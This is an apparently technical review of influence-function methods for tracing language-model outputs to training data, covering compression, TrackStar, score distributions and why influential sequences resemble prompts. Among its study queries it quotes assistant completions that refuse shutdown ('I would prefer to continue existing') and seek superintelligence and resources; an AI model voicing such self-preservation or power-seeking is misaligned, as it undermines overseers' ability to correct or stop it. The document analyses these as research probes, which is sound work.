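*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* extrapolated from the distribution of influence scores to decide how much text to search. For most queries, it estimated that 5 million unfiltered sequences would be enough to find ten as influential as the top ten from the filtered search. The study scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens.

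This was only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and Grosse and colleagues think they probably missed sequences more influential than any they found. A partial scan is much better for identifying common types of influential text than for ruling out a single unusually important source. Suppose a scan covers 3% of a corpus. If the model learned something from 1,000 similar passages, the scan should find about 30 of them, which is enough to show what kind of text was responsible. If the model learned it from a single passage, the scan has a 97% chance of missing that passage.

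Grosse and colleagues also filtered the results after scoring them. Sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often seemed irrelevant, so the researchers marked them as spurious and usually showed the highest-ranked sequence that passed the filter. They left open whether the excluded sequences are errors of the algorithm or real effects. If some are real, the published examples make influential text look more relevant than it is.

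### Compressing the training gradients

Query batching works only if all the queries are known in advance, because a new query requires another scan. A reusable index would store every training gradient, but the gradients are far too large. At four bytes per number, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 gigabytes, so gradients for the 365 million passages in the corpus of Chang and colleagues would take nearly 12 million terabytes.

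Projection methods shorten each gradient from *n* numbers, one for each parameter, to a much smaller number, *k*. They multiply it by a matrix *P* with *k* rows and *n* columns, then apply the influence formula to the shortened vectors:

score = (*Pq*)ᵀ (*PHP*ᵀ)⁻¹ (*Ps*).

The curvature matrix is now only *k* × *k*, and the index can answer a new query without recomputing any training gradients.

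TRAK fills *P* with random numbers, which approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. The method depends on the model's output changing roughly linearly with its parameters. *TRAK* (2023) tested the method on image classifiers, a model that links images to text, and the language models BERT and mT5.

Random projection adds noise that can hide weak effects. The dot product of two perpendicular gradients of length 1 is zero, but after projection to *k* dimensions it is typically about 1/√*k* away from zero, or about 0.016 when *k* = 4,096. Among millions of unrelated sequences, a few will reach about five times that by chance, or 0.08. A sequence whose true similarity to the query is 0.03 would be hard to pick out from them.

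The projection matrix can also be enormous. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, calculate that reducing an 8-billion-parameter gradient to about 4,000 numbers would take a matrix of 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, uses the same layer structure as K-FAC. It shortens the inputs *a* and the output gradients *g* separately, with two small matrices, before multiplying them. LoGra therefore never has to form the full gradient, and its projection matrices take about one gigabyte.

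Choe and colleagues ran LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a dataset of one billion tokens. LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as EK-FAC, using a fifth of the GPU memory. Much of this speedup presumably comes from reading stored gradients instead of recomputing them.

### What projection discards

Grosse and colleagues doubted that low-dimensional projections would work well. Multiplying by the inverse curvature boosts the directions where gradients are usually small, which makes most directions about equally important. Any projection to a few thousand dimensions would then lose most of the information.

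Choe and colleagues reply, in effect, that damping has already removed much of it. Let *h* be the curvature along one direction. If each gradient is measured relative to its usual size in that direction, the direction's contribution to the score has a weight of

*h*/(*h* + λ).

With λ = 1, a direction with a curvature of 100 has a weight of 0.99, and one with a curvature of 0.01 has a weight of about 0.01. Damping therefore shrinks the contribution of low-curvature directions gradually, while a projection that keeps only high-curvature directions removes the rest entirely. LoGra can use K-FAC to choose such a projection.

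The disagreement is about how many directions have curvature well above the damping. Chang and colleagues provide some evidence by varying the number of dimensions in their index. At 65,536 dimensions, results had begun to level off for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters but were still improving for the 8-billion-parameter model. They think factual queries need many dimensions because separate facts about many people and places are hard to compress. If so, projection is most likely to hide passages that taught the model one specific, rarely mentioned fact.

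A badly placed cut-off can also reverse a ranking. In the two-parameter example, keeping only the high-curvature parameter would reduce sequence B's score from 1.005 to 0.005 and sequence A's from 0.13 to 0.03, putting A first.

### TrackStar

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, combines projection with several corrections. It converts each gradient, whether from a query or a training passage, as follows:

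1. Divide each entry by the square root of *V*, a running estimate of that entry's average squared size. The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters during training, already keeps this estimate.
2. Project the result to 65,536 numbers, using the same two-sided method as LoGra.
3. Multiply by *R*^(−1/2), where *R* is an estimate of the curvature in the projected space.
4. Rescale the result to length 1.

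The score is the dot product of the two converted gradients. Applying *R*^(−1/2) to each gradient has the same effect as putting *R*⁻¹ between the two original gradients. Unlike Grosse and colleagues, Chang and colleagues included the attention layers and left out only the layer that converts tokens into numbers.

The curvature estimate mixes two sources:

*R* = *w* *R*(queries) + (1 − *w*) *R*(training).

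Chang and colleagues used queries that followed fixed templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Without the first term, many of the top passages merely resembled the template. The first term includes the queries' own gradients, which raises the curvature in the directions they share and so reduces the weight of passages that affect all the queries alike. For the full corpus, they set *w* to 0.99.

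This mixing is designed to hide sequences that taught the model how to handle the task in general. This helps someone trace a particular fact, but it would mislead someone asking how the model learned to complete such sentences. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of what to suppress is somewhat subjective.

Rescaling each gradient to length 1 helps keep long or unusual passages, which have large gradients, from ranking near the top for many unrelated queries, but it could also demote passages that have large effects. Chang and colleagues tested this by taking a single further training step on each top-ranked passage and measuring the change in the correct answer's probability. In a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, rescaling alone increased the average gain from 0.35% to 0.65%, and the full method reached 0.90%. The corrections therefore seem to remove more noise than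 real influence, at least when the effect is measured at the end of training.

Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to their 8-billion-parameter model and its entire 160-billion-token pretraining corpus, so prefiltering did not exclude any passages. The index took up 87 terabytes. However, the gradients still come from the finished model. They suspect that very common facts, such as that Munich is in Germany, are learned so early that the relevant passages have only small gradients by the end of training.

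### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids computing the inverse Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of the model. The sampler takes ordinary gradient steps on small batches of training data, with added noise and a pull towards the trained parameters. The method estimates influence from the covariance between a training sequence's loss and the query's output across these versions. If the query's log-probability tends to be high when the loss on a sequence is low, the sequence probably helps.

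Why sampling can replace an inverse is clearest when the training loss is quadratic. The sampled parameters then vary more in directions with low curvature than in directions with high curvature, and with suitably scaled noise their covariance matrix is (1/*N*)*H*⁻¹. If two quantities change linearly with the parameters and have gradients *q* and *s*, their covariance is (1/*N*)*q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*s*, which is the original influence score. The pull towards the trained parameters acts as damping.

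Sampling avoids the errors caused by K-FAC's assumptions but introduces random error. With 1,000 independent samples, an estimated correlation is typically off by about 0.03, so sequences with weaker relationships to the query are hard to distinguish from noise. The method also needs each candidate's loss under every sampled version of the model, which means 1,000 model runs per candidate. It therefore saves computation on the inverse but needs more to search the corpus.

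### Training on the query

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual calculation in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They make two copies of the trained model and take ten steps that make the query more probable in one copy and less probable in the other. Each step divides each parameter's gradient by an estimate of the curvature for that parameter. They then rank the training sequences by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

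For small steps, this gives approximately the same ranking as the curvature-adjusted dot product, ignoring sign, because the effect of a query on a sequence mirrors the effect of the sequence on the query. The method only runs the two copies on each sequence, so it needs no training gradients. However, every new query needs two new copies and another pass over the corpus. Grosse and colleagues had already noted that avoiding training gradients in an earlier method saved only a small constant factor.

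Berdoz and colleagues use the absolute difference in loss, so a sequence that made the query less likely can rank as highly as one that made it more likely. Their method also treats each parameter separately, which ignores the interactions between parameters that K-FAC partly captures. They tested it on small GPT-2-style models trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text and 2 million tokens of literature. The corpus used with TrackStar was about 700 times as large as the Wikipedia dataset.

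### From a fine-tuned model back to pretraining

All these methods usually score the data from a single stage of training. Multi-stage influence functions extend the calculation from a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data. Suppose fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty, (μ/2)‖θ − θ(pre)‖², for moving away from the pretrained parameters θ(pre). Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating, as in the original derivation, shows how a small change in the pretrained parameters carries over:

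change in fine-tuned parameters = μ(*H*(fine) + μ*I*)⁻¹ × change in pretrained parameters,

where *H*(fine) is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. The influence of a pretraining sequence therefore involves two inverse curvatures, one for each stage.

The extra factor shrinks changes in the directions that the fine-tuning data constrains and leaves changes in other directions almost intact. A pretraining sequence could therefore influence the pretrained model strongly but the final assistant only slightly, because fine-tuning overrode its effect.

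Fine-tuning in practice may not fit this description. Grosse and colleagues explain that many different parameter settings can fit the fine-tuning data equally well, and which one the model reaches depends heavily on the optimizer and on what the model learned in pretraining. Influence functions don't model this dependence, and a quadratic penalty is a crude substitute for it. The method could therefore miss sequences that affected the course of fine-tuning more than the final parameters.

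### Software

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that offers both main ways of searching a corpus, so researchers no longer have to build these systems from scratch. The library can save compressed gradients in an index for later queries, or score uncompressed gradients as it computes them and save only the scores. The index suits a team that will run many queries over time. Scoring during the search avoids projection errors but requires the queries in advance.

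Bergson can search a large index exactly or with a faster, approximate nearest-neighbour search. The approximate search doesn't compare the query with every stored gradient, so it can miss a sequence that an exact search would rank highly.

Quirke and colleagues compared several methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retraining it on 400 different subsets of the data. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.26 for EK-FAC without compression and 0.18 for TrackStar. They consider the lower figure consistent with TrackStar's compression, although its rescaling could also contribute. Methods that follow the whole training run did better, but they need copies of the model saved during training, which developers often don't release.

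The library in Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, can reduce storage without losing any information. Instead of a layer's full gradient, it can keep the inputs *a* and output gradients *g* for each token. The dot product of two full gradients can be computed exactly from these parts:

⟨gradient 1, gradient 2⟩ = Σ (*a*ₜ · *a*ᵤ)(*g*ₜ · *g*ᵤ),

where *t* runs over the tokens of one sequence and *u* over those of the other. For 512 tokens and the layer in the earlier table, the parts take about 10 million numbers instead of 67 million. The work grows with the square of the sequence length, so for long sequences it can be cheaper to build the full gradient. The library estimates both costs for each layer and chooses the lower one.

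Liu and colleagues ran plain gradient comparison, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four GPUs and projected gradients. Each run scored only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. The calculation now fits in memory for a model twice the size of the largest in the 2023 study, but searching that model's pretraining corpus would still require computing a gradient for every sequence in it.

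## How much a single training sequence contributes

Grosse and colleagues scanned more than 5 million unfiltered training sequences to measure the distribution of influence scores. They plotted the highest scores on the 52-billion-parameter model for eight queries, seven of them written as exchanges with an AI assistant. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any query.

### From scores to probabilities

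A score of 0.1 nats multiplies the completion's probability by *e*^0.1, or about 1.105, which would raise a probability of 0.57 to 0.63. The formula that Grosse and colleagues give for their search omits the factor 1/*N*, but the scores must include that factor to give the effect of one copy of a sequence.

Most of the completions in the study are much longer than "George Washington". Suppose a completion has an information content of 60 nats for a model that has not yet learned anything relevant to it. Its probability is then about 9 × 10⁻²⁷, and training would have to supply 60 nats to make it certain. If scores could simply be added, this is how many sequences it would take:

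| Score of each sequence | Factor by which one copy multiplies the probability | Sequences needed to reach 60 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 600 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 60 |

The sum is only an illustration, because each score describes the finished model and similar sequences may teach the same thing. But 0.1 is far below 60, and Grosse and colleagues conclude from such a gap that the model learned these completions from many sequences rather than from one or a handful. A single typical top-ranked sequence could account for the completion only if the scores were too small by a factor of hundreds. Such a large error is conceivable, since the scores depend on the damping and leave out the attention layers.

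A score covers the whole completion. If the 60-nat completion has 60 tokens, a score of 0.1 corresponds to an average increase of only 0.0017 in each token's log-probability. Longer completions can therefore get higher scores, which makes scores for different queries hard to compare. For a query that continues the Gettysburg Address, the top sequence on the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.452. For one that completes the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the top sequence scored 0.009. Both sequences contain the exact passage. The Gettysburg completion is about five times as long, but its score is 50 times as high, so length explains only part of the difference.

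### The shape of the tail

For each query, Grosse and colleagues fitted several curves to the top 500 scores from 5 million sequences (the top 0.01%). A power law fitted best for most queries. Under a power law, multiplying the score by a given factor always divides the number of sequences above it by the same number. If 100 sequences score above 0.02 and 40 score above 0.04, about 16 should score above 0.08. Very high scores become rare much more slowly than they would under a bell curve.

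The exponent α sets how fast sequences become rare as their influence increases. The three lowest exponents the study reports are 2.1 for a query about making paperclips, 2.28 for the query in which an assistant refuses to be shut down, and 2.57 for "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". Grosse and colleagues state that the fitted distributions for these three queries have an infinite standard deviation.

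That statement does not agree with the formula they print. The formula gives the fraction of scores at or below *x* as

1 − (*x*/*x*(min))^(−α),

where *x*(min) is the score at which the tail begins. On this reading, the variance is infinite only if α is 2 or less, and all three exponents are above 2.

The statement is true under the other common convention, in which α is the exponent of the density. The density, which gives the relative frequency of scores near *x*, then falls in proportion to *x*^(−α). The variance depends on the average of *x*², which is calculated by summing *x*² × *x*^(−α), or *x*^(2−α), over all scores in the tail. This sum is infinite if α is 3 or less, as it is for all three queries. The study's general rule, that the *n*th moment (the average of *xⁿ*) is infinite when α is less than *n* + 1, also follows this convention. The exponent in the printed formula should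 therefore probably be −(α − 1).

| Query | α | Doubling the score divides the count by (density convention) | Doubling the score divides the count by (formula as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Shutdown | 2.28 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Water | 2.57 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

The infinite variance is a property of the fitted curve, since any finite list of scores has a finite variance. The variance measured in a scan would tend to keep growing as the scan got longer, because each extension could turn up a score far above all the earlier ones. The real effects are bounded, however, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If a completion's log-probability is −60, for example, no sequence can raise it by more than 60 nats.

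The evidence for the power law is reasonable but not strong. Grosse and colleagues tested each fit by generating artificial data from the fitted curve and calculating how often it lay further from the curve than the real scores did. They follow the convention that a result of 0.1 or below rules out the power law. The shutdown query scored 0.92 and the paperclip query 0.60, but the water query scored 0.01, so the test rejects one of the three fits behind the claim of infinite variance. It also rejects the fit for a query about the assistant's objective function, and another query scored 0.10, which is on the threshold.

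They compared the power law with other curves, including the exponential and the Weibull, but not with the log-normal. A log-normal curve can look much like a power law over a limited range, and its variance is always finite. With only 500 scores per query, the two could be hard to tell apart.

### Extrapolating beyond the scan

The exact shape of the tail matters because the scan covered only a fraction of the corpus. Suppose the corpus is 100 times as large as the scan and the highest score in the scan is 0.1. With the shutdown query's exponent and the density convention, the highest score in the whole corpus should be about 36 times as high, or 3.6, which would multiply the completion's probability by 37. The printed formula would give a highest score of only about 0.75. The corpus may therefore contain scores above 1 even though the scan found none.

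The word-filtered search provides some evidence that the unfiltered scan did not miss a sequence with a much higher score. If one sequence had supplied most of a completion's wording, the filter would probably have found it, yet for most queries the filtered search's top scores were no higher than those expected in the unfiltered scan. Both searches could still have missed a sequence that had a very high score but shared little wording with the completion.

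The researchers also report that influence scores declined gradually from the top of the ranking, and that they never saw a single sequence dominate the influence on a query. For a query about who brought the Ring to Mount Doom in *The Lord of the Rings*, the six top-ranked sequences on the 52-billion-parameter model scored from 0.119 down to 0.097. The steepest decline among the seven queries with lists of top scores was from 0.375 to 0.131, for a word problem about babysitting wages.

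### Concentrated influence without a dominant source

On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. This is consistent with the finding that no single sequence contributes much, because 1% of a large scan is still many sequences. In a scan of 5 million sequences, the top 1% is 50,000 sequences. If they account for 52% of the positive influence, each accounts for about 0.001% of it on average.

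A share held by the top 1% does not show how much the output depends on any one sequence. Imagine two sets of 1,000 sequences:

- In set A, ten sequences score 0.05 each and the other 990 score 0.0005 each.
- In set B, one sequence scores 0.5 and the other 999 score 0.0005 each.

In both sets, the top 1% of sequences account for about half of the total influence. Removing the highest-scoring sequence would lower the completion's probability by about 5% in set A and about 39% in set B. Researchers need the sizes of the individual scores to distinguish the two sets. The scores on the 52-billion-parameter model look much more like those in set A.

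Even with the heaviest of the fitted tails, which has an exponent of 2.1, influence would be spread across many sequences. If scores were spaced as the power law predicts, the top sequence would hold about 11% of the combined influence of the top 500, and a smaller share of the total, which also includes the millions of sequences below them.

In its plain-language account of the study, Anthropic says that a small fraction of the training data makes up most of the influence. If that fraction means 1%, the measured concentration is weaker than this suggests, since 1% of the data accounted for barely more than half of the influence even for the most concentrated query. Anthropic also places the model's responses somewhere between splicing together a handful of examples and drawing evenly on millions, which fits the measurements better.

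Grosse and colleagues call the concentration figures very crude. The calculation discards negative scores, which overstates the contribution of weak sequences if many of their scores are noise that would otherwise cancel out. Suppose that in set A, the scores of the 990 weak sequences are pure noise, half of them 0.001 and half −0.001. They sum to zero, so the ten strong sequences account for all the net influence. Discarding the negative scores makes the weak sequences appear to contribute 0.495 and reduces the strong sequences' share to about half.

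The noise thus inflates the total and makes influence look more evenly spread than it is. The researchers suspect that their figures understate how concentrated influence is, but they know of no good way to correct them. A correction could lower the estimate of how many sequences matter, perhaps from millions to thousands, but it would not raise any individual sequence's score.

### Scores on smaller and larger models

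The study prints scores beside many of its example sequences, which allows a rough comparison between models. For a query in which an assistant rejects a proposed trade between its helpfulness and its harmlessness, the example shown for the 810-million-parameter model scored 0.681, and the one for the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.126. The corresponding scores were 0.122 and 0.055 for the inflation query, and 2.570 and 0.096 for a query that asks for false information and gets a satirical account of Canada's prime minister. The last two scores mean that one copy of the example sequence would make the completion about 13 times as likely on the smaller model but only about 1.1 times as likely on the larger one.

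All three pairs differ in the same direction, but the queries are not a random sample. Each pair compares two different sequences, so it doesn't show how much the same text affects a small model and a large one. The examples also depend on the filter for spurious sequences. For the inflation query, six sequences scoring between 0.151 and 0.190 ranked above the 0.122 example on the smaller model, so the filter had presumably excluded all six.

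More scores come from a part of the study in which crowdworkers described the top-ranked sequences for seven queries, including those that the filter would have excluded. The highest score for each query was:

| Query | 810 million parameters | 6.4 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.790 | 0.637 | 0.126 |
| How inflation is measured | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.055 |
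| First US president | 0.107 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Who brought the Ring to Mount Doom | 0.409 | 0.715 | 0.119 |
| Path of a bullet without gravity | 0.366 | 0.454 | 0.061 |
| Code for a binary search | 0.277 | 0.066 | 0.027 |
| Babysitting wages | 9.924 | 0.456 | 0.375 |

The largest model has the lowest top score for all seven queries, so the decline in the three pairs is probably not due to which examples the researchers chose to display. But the scores do not fall steadily with model size, since three of the seven are higher on the 6.4-billion-parameter model than on the 810-million-parameter one.

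These figures do not show that single sequences matter less to larger models. The damping varied with each model's curvature, and the curvature approximation was coarser for the largest model, so the scores may not be comparable across models. Several of the completions also came from an assistant larger than any model in the study. The smallest model probably assigned those completions a lower probability than the larger models did, which left more room for a single sequence to raise it.

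The highest score in a scan is also an unstable measure when the tail is heavy. If the power law for the shutdown query is right, the middle half of the top scores from repeated scans of the same size would span a factor of about 3.4. The twofold difference in the displayed pair for the inflation query is well within that range, at least if the scans for the two models covered different text. The 27-fold difference for the satirical query is harder to explain by chance.

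The score of 9.924 implies that one more copy of a passage about German politics would make a correct answer about babysitting wages some 20,000 times as likely. All six top-ranked sequences for that query on the smallest model scored above 4, and most were computer code with no clear connection to the problem. Effects this large from a single copy are hard to believe. Either the approximate curvature produced an error, or the straight-line estimate was extended far beyond the small changes for which it is reliable. The finding that no sequence scored above 1 applies only to the eight plotted queries on the largest model.

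### Distributions from other methods

Some later work reports distributions of influence scores in units that cannot be converted to nats. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which fine-tunes language models as tutors for languages with little digital text, plots each training example's average score over a validation set. Most of the scores are positive, but they are plain gradient products, so their size depends on the scale of the gradients.

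The mostly positive scores may also be weak evidence about pretraining. Fine-tuning examples usually share a task and a format, so a training step on one is likely to help with the rest. Averaging over a whole validation set also hides how much any one answer depends on a single training example.

The sampling method in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* starts with covariances, which have a scale. Texts whose loss varies a lot between sampled versions of the model can dominate these scores, so the paper also converts them into correlations by dividing each covariance by the typical variation of the training text's loss and of the query's loss. This removes the scale, so a correlation of 0.3 could belong to a sequence that changes the query's loss by a tenth of a nat or by a millionth of a nat.

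## Why influential sequences resemble the prompt

Influential sequences tend to resemble the query because training that changes a layer's response to one text also changes its response to any other text that the layer represents in a similar way.

### Two similarities multiplied together

A single token's gradient for a layer's weights is *g a*ᵀ, where *a* is the input to the layer and *g* is the change in the layer's output that would raise the log-probability of the following text fastest. Let *a*₁ and *g*₁ belong to a token in the query, and *a*₂ and *g*₂ to a token in a training sequence. A small training step on the training token adds η *g*₂*a*₂ᵀ to the weights, where η is the size of the step. When the layer next receives the query token's input, its output shifts by

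η *g*₂ (*a*₂ᵀ*a*₁).

If the two inputs have nothing in common, *a*₂ᵀ*a*₁ is zero and the output doesn't move. The effect on the query's log-probability also depends on whether the shift goes in a useful direction, so it equals

η (*a*₁ᵀ*a*₂)(*g*₁ᵀ*g*₂).

The influence score adds a correction for curvature. With K-FAC's two matrices, *A* for the inputs and *S* for the output gradients, each pair of tokens contributes

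(*a*₁ᵀ *A*⁻¹ *a*₂)(*g*₁ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *g*₂),

and the full score is the sum over all layers and all pairs of tokens, divided by *N*. Grosse and colleagues don't write the score in this form, but it follows from their K-FAC formulas. A training token therefore scores high if it produces internal activations like those of the query and also requires a similar change in the layer's output.

The numbers below are invented, for the point in the presidential query where the model has read "was" and must predict "George".

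| Training text | Next word | Input similarity | Output similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nation's first president was | George | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| The first President of France was | Louis | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.07 |
| The lead singer of Wham! was | George | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Preheat the oven to | 200 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The French example has nearly the right context but the wrong answer, and the pop singer example has the right name in the wrong context. Neither scores well, because the score is a product and is small when either factor is small.

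The curvature matrices also give more weight to resemblances in rare features. Suppose one entry of the input is active for all English prose, with a value of 5 on both tokens and an average square of 25 across the corpus. Another is active only for text about the US presidency, with a value of 1 on both tokens and an average square of 0.01. Without *A*⁻¹, English prose contributes 25 to the input similarity and the presidency contributes 1. If the two entries vary independently, multiplying by *A*⁻¹ changes these contributions to 1 and 100. BM25 similarly gives rare words more weight, but here the rare features are in the model's activations.

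The factorisation is exact only for K-FAC without damping. Damped EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used, divides each combination of an input direction *i* and an output direction *j* by its own number, Λᵢⱼ + λ. The sum splits into two factors only if every number in this table is the product of a row factor and a column factor. For example, a table with the rows (1, 10) and (10, 100) meets this condition, because the lower row is ten times the upper one. Damping of 1 changes the rows to (2, 11) and (11, 101). The lower row is then 5.5 times the upper one in the left column but about 9.2 times in the right, so the sum no longer splits into separate input and output similarities. Each term in the sum is still nonzero only if the tokens overlap in both an input direction and an output direction.

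### Shared words in a small model, shared themes in a large one

The vectors *a* and *g* come from the model under study, so which passages count as similar depends on that model. If a small network represents a passage mainly by its words, passages with the same words will influence each other. If a larger network also represents what a passage is about, texts on the same theme can influence each other without sharing any distinctive words.

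Grosse and colleagues found this difference between their 810-million-parameter and 52-billion-parameter models. In the shutdown query, the assistant's refusal includes the words "I would prefer to continue existing and learning". For the smaller model, all 20 of the most influential sequences shared short runs of tokens with the query but had little or no connection to its meaning. One describes how Anglican churches in colonial America had grown used to existing without a local bishop. Another argues that an Israeli government without a majority had no right to "continue existing", and a third mentions stock-market colleges that want to continue existing.

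On the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence comes from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal talks to the crew members who are about to leave it behind. The story of the man dying in the desert comes next. The top result of the word-filtered search was a comic dialogue among a chronically ill person's body parts. Grosse and colleagues see a shared theme of wanting to go on living or operating when the end may be near. This theme fits the Hal and desert stories reasonably well, but it is broad enough to fit a great deal of fiction.

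In the trade query, the assistant objects that a deal between its helpfulness and its harmlessness would encourage a race to the bottom. The example for the smaller model is a discussion of parody that happens to contain the phrase "a race to the bottom". For the larger model, it is an article on designing an AI agent's objectives so that, for instance, a cleaning robot doesn't damage the floor while trying new methods.

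For the inflation query, both displayed sequences contain the answer. The sequence for the smaller model is an economics text that names the Consumer Price Index as the most common measure of inflation, and the one for the larger model is a set of quiz questions that includes almost the same statement. It is hard to tell here whether the sequences match the query in wording or in meaning, because a text that explains how to measure inflation will usually contain the words "inflation" and "Consumer Price Index".

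The satirical query about Canada's prime minister gives better evidence because Grosse and colleagues describe the top 50 sequences for each model, and a pattern across 50 sequences is much less likely than a single example to be an accident of selection. For the smaller model, all 50 contain keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback", but have no deeper connection to it. For the larger model, the 50 contain political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

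### Influence across languages

Translating a query removes most of the wording it shares with the training sequences, so it tests whether influence can follow meaning alone. For each of their four models, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and another ten for "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same English sequences again.

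On the 810-million-parameter model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence increased with model size across the 6.4-billion, 22-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. The larger models presumably produce partly overlapping activations for English and Korean passages on the same subject, so a training step on one also affects the model's predictions on the other.

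The test covers only two queries and twenty sequences per model. The translated shutdown query keeps the English labels for the human's and the assistant's turns, so it still shares some tokens with the English sequences, although the water query has no such labels. A stronger test would also have scored unrelated English sequences on the Korean and Turkish queries, to check that influence depends on the subject and not just on the text being in English. Even so, shared vocabulary can hardly explain why the effect grows with scale, since the queries were worded the same for every model.

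### Which layers carry which resemblance

The influence score is a sum over layers, and each layer's part can be divided further by token:

influence score ≈ (1/*N*) Σ(layers) Σ(tokens) *q*(layer)ᵀ (*G*(layer) + λ*I*)⁻¹ *s*(layer, token).

Grosse and colleagues divided the 52-billion-parameter model's layers into nine blocks and averaged the influence scores of the top 500 sequences for each of 50 queries. The average influence was nearly the same in every block, but the distribution varied by query. Influence was mostly in the upper layers for memorised quotations and in the middle layers for role-playing.

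The top 10,000 sequences from the original scan were ranked again using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers, to see what each part of the network contributes. In one of the queries, an assistant asked about its goals answers that it wants to become superintelligent and acquire resources "in order to survive and thrive".

| Layers used | Top sequence for the superintelligence query | Top sequence for the inflation query |
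|---|---|---|
| Upper third | How businesses can learn fast enough "to survive and thrive" | Retail inflation in India and its Consumer Price Index |
| Middle third | Why a machine with a goal would resist being switched off | A list of economic indicators, such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence |
| Lower third | Predictions about fake "superintelligent" video | A monthly report on the Consumer Price Index |

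The sequences from the upper and lower layers share phrases with the query, while those from the middle layers share its subject. The middle-layer sequence for the inflation query, for example, doesn't mention the Consumer Price Index. Anthropic summarises the pattern as detailed wording at the bottom and top of the network and more abstract themes in the middle.

The product of similarities suggests why. Inputs to the lowest layers are still close to the words just read, so they are highly similar only when the words are similar. Output gradients in the highest layers relate closely to the next token, so high similarity there requires a similar continuation. In the middle layers, both the inputs and the output gradients are several steps away from actual words.

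Earlier studies often scored only a network's final layer to save computation. These results suggest that this shortcut would favour texts that share wording with the completion, so a researcher who used it might overestimate how much influence depends on shared wording. The differences between layers were less consistent in the 810-million-parameter model, which showed no clear pattern for maths and programming queries.

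### Why a token's score is not the effect of deleting it

The same formula gives a score for each token, which helps locate the influential part of a long sequence. But a token's score measures the weight update that training makes at that token's position, which depends on the whole sequence. The activations *a* contain information about earlier tokens, and the gradient *g* contains information about later tokens because the output at one position affects later predictions. For example, if a network stores the meaning of a sentence at the full stop, the full stop could receive a high score even though deleting it would change little.

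The most influential sequence for the water query contains the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". The simple token scores highlight "of", where the model has to predict "hydrogen". Grosse and colleagues also scored each token separately as an input and as a prediction target. For the target score, they imagine removing only that token's prediction from the loss. For the input score, they imagine shrinking the token's input embedding. "Water" has the highest influence as an input, and "hydrogen" has the highest as a target.

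The prediction scores don't require a separate gradient for each token. Let θ′ be the parameters after a small step of size α in the direction *G*⁻¹*q*, which makes the query more probable. The influence of predicting token *y*ₜ is then approximately proportional to

[log *p*(*y*ₜ; θ′) − log *p*(*y*ₜ; θ)]/α.

Running the training sequence through the model once with each set of parameters gives this value for every token. For the story of the man in the desert, the simple method highlighted words such as "he" and "well", while the prediction scores highlighted "monster" and "anything to drink". The latter are more closely linked to survival, which supports the thematic reading of that story. However, Grosse and colleagues could learn little from whether a token's score was positive or negative.

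### The effect of word order

Influence seems to depend on the order of a sentence's parts as well as on resemblance. Grosse and colleagues noticed that the influential sequences for the presidential query consistently mentioned the presidency before the name. "George Washington was the first President of the United States" reverses that order, though it contains the same words and the same fact as the query. BM25 would give both orders the same score.

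They tested this with invented facts, so that the model could not already know the answer. One query has the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff". The other states that a substance called gleem is composed of "hydrogenium and oxium". For each query, they wrote a set of artificial training sequences and calculated what influence each would have:

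- Rewording the sentence preserved the influence, as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the description.
- Removing the name reduced the influence to nearly zero, and irrelevant sentences also scored close to zero.
- Changing the meaning reduced the influence.
- Putting the name before the description reduced the influence substantially, but not to zero.
- Removing the description from the reversed sentence made no further difference.

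Since "Zorald Pfaff" has the same influence with or without the presidency, the score that remains after the reversal must come from the name alone. Learning to predict "Pfaff" after "Zorald" would plausibly help with the completion whatever else the sentence contained. The study's abstract describes the influence as falling to near zero, which is accurate for the relation between name and office but not for the whole score.

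Translation shows the same effect. For a query with an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the top 100 sequences also had English first. In the example Grosse and colleagues print, a sequence with English before Mandarin scored 0.116, the same sentences with Mandarin first scored 0.030, and the Mandarin alone scored 0.020. They describe the reduction across the top sequences as at least tenfold, but in this example the score fell only about fourfold. Subtracting the Mandarin-only score from both figures leaves 0.096 and 0.010 for the pairing of the two languages, which is a nearly tenfold reduction.

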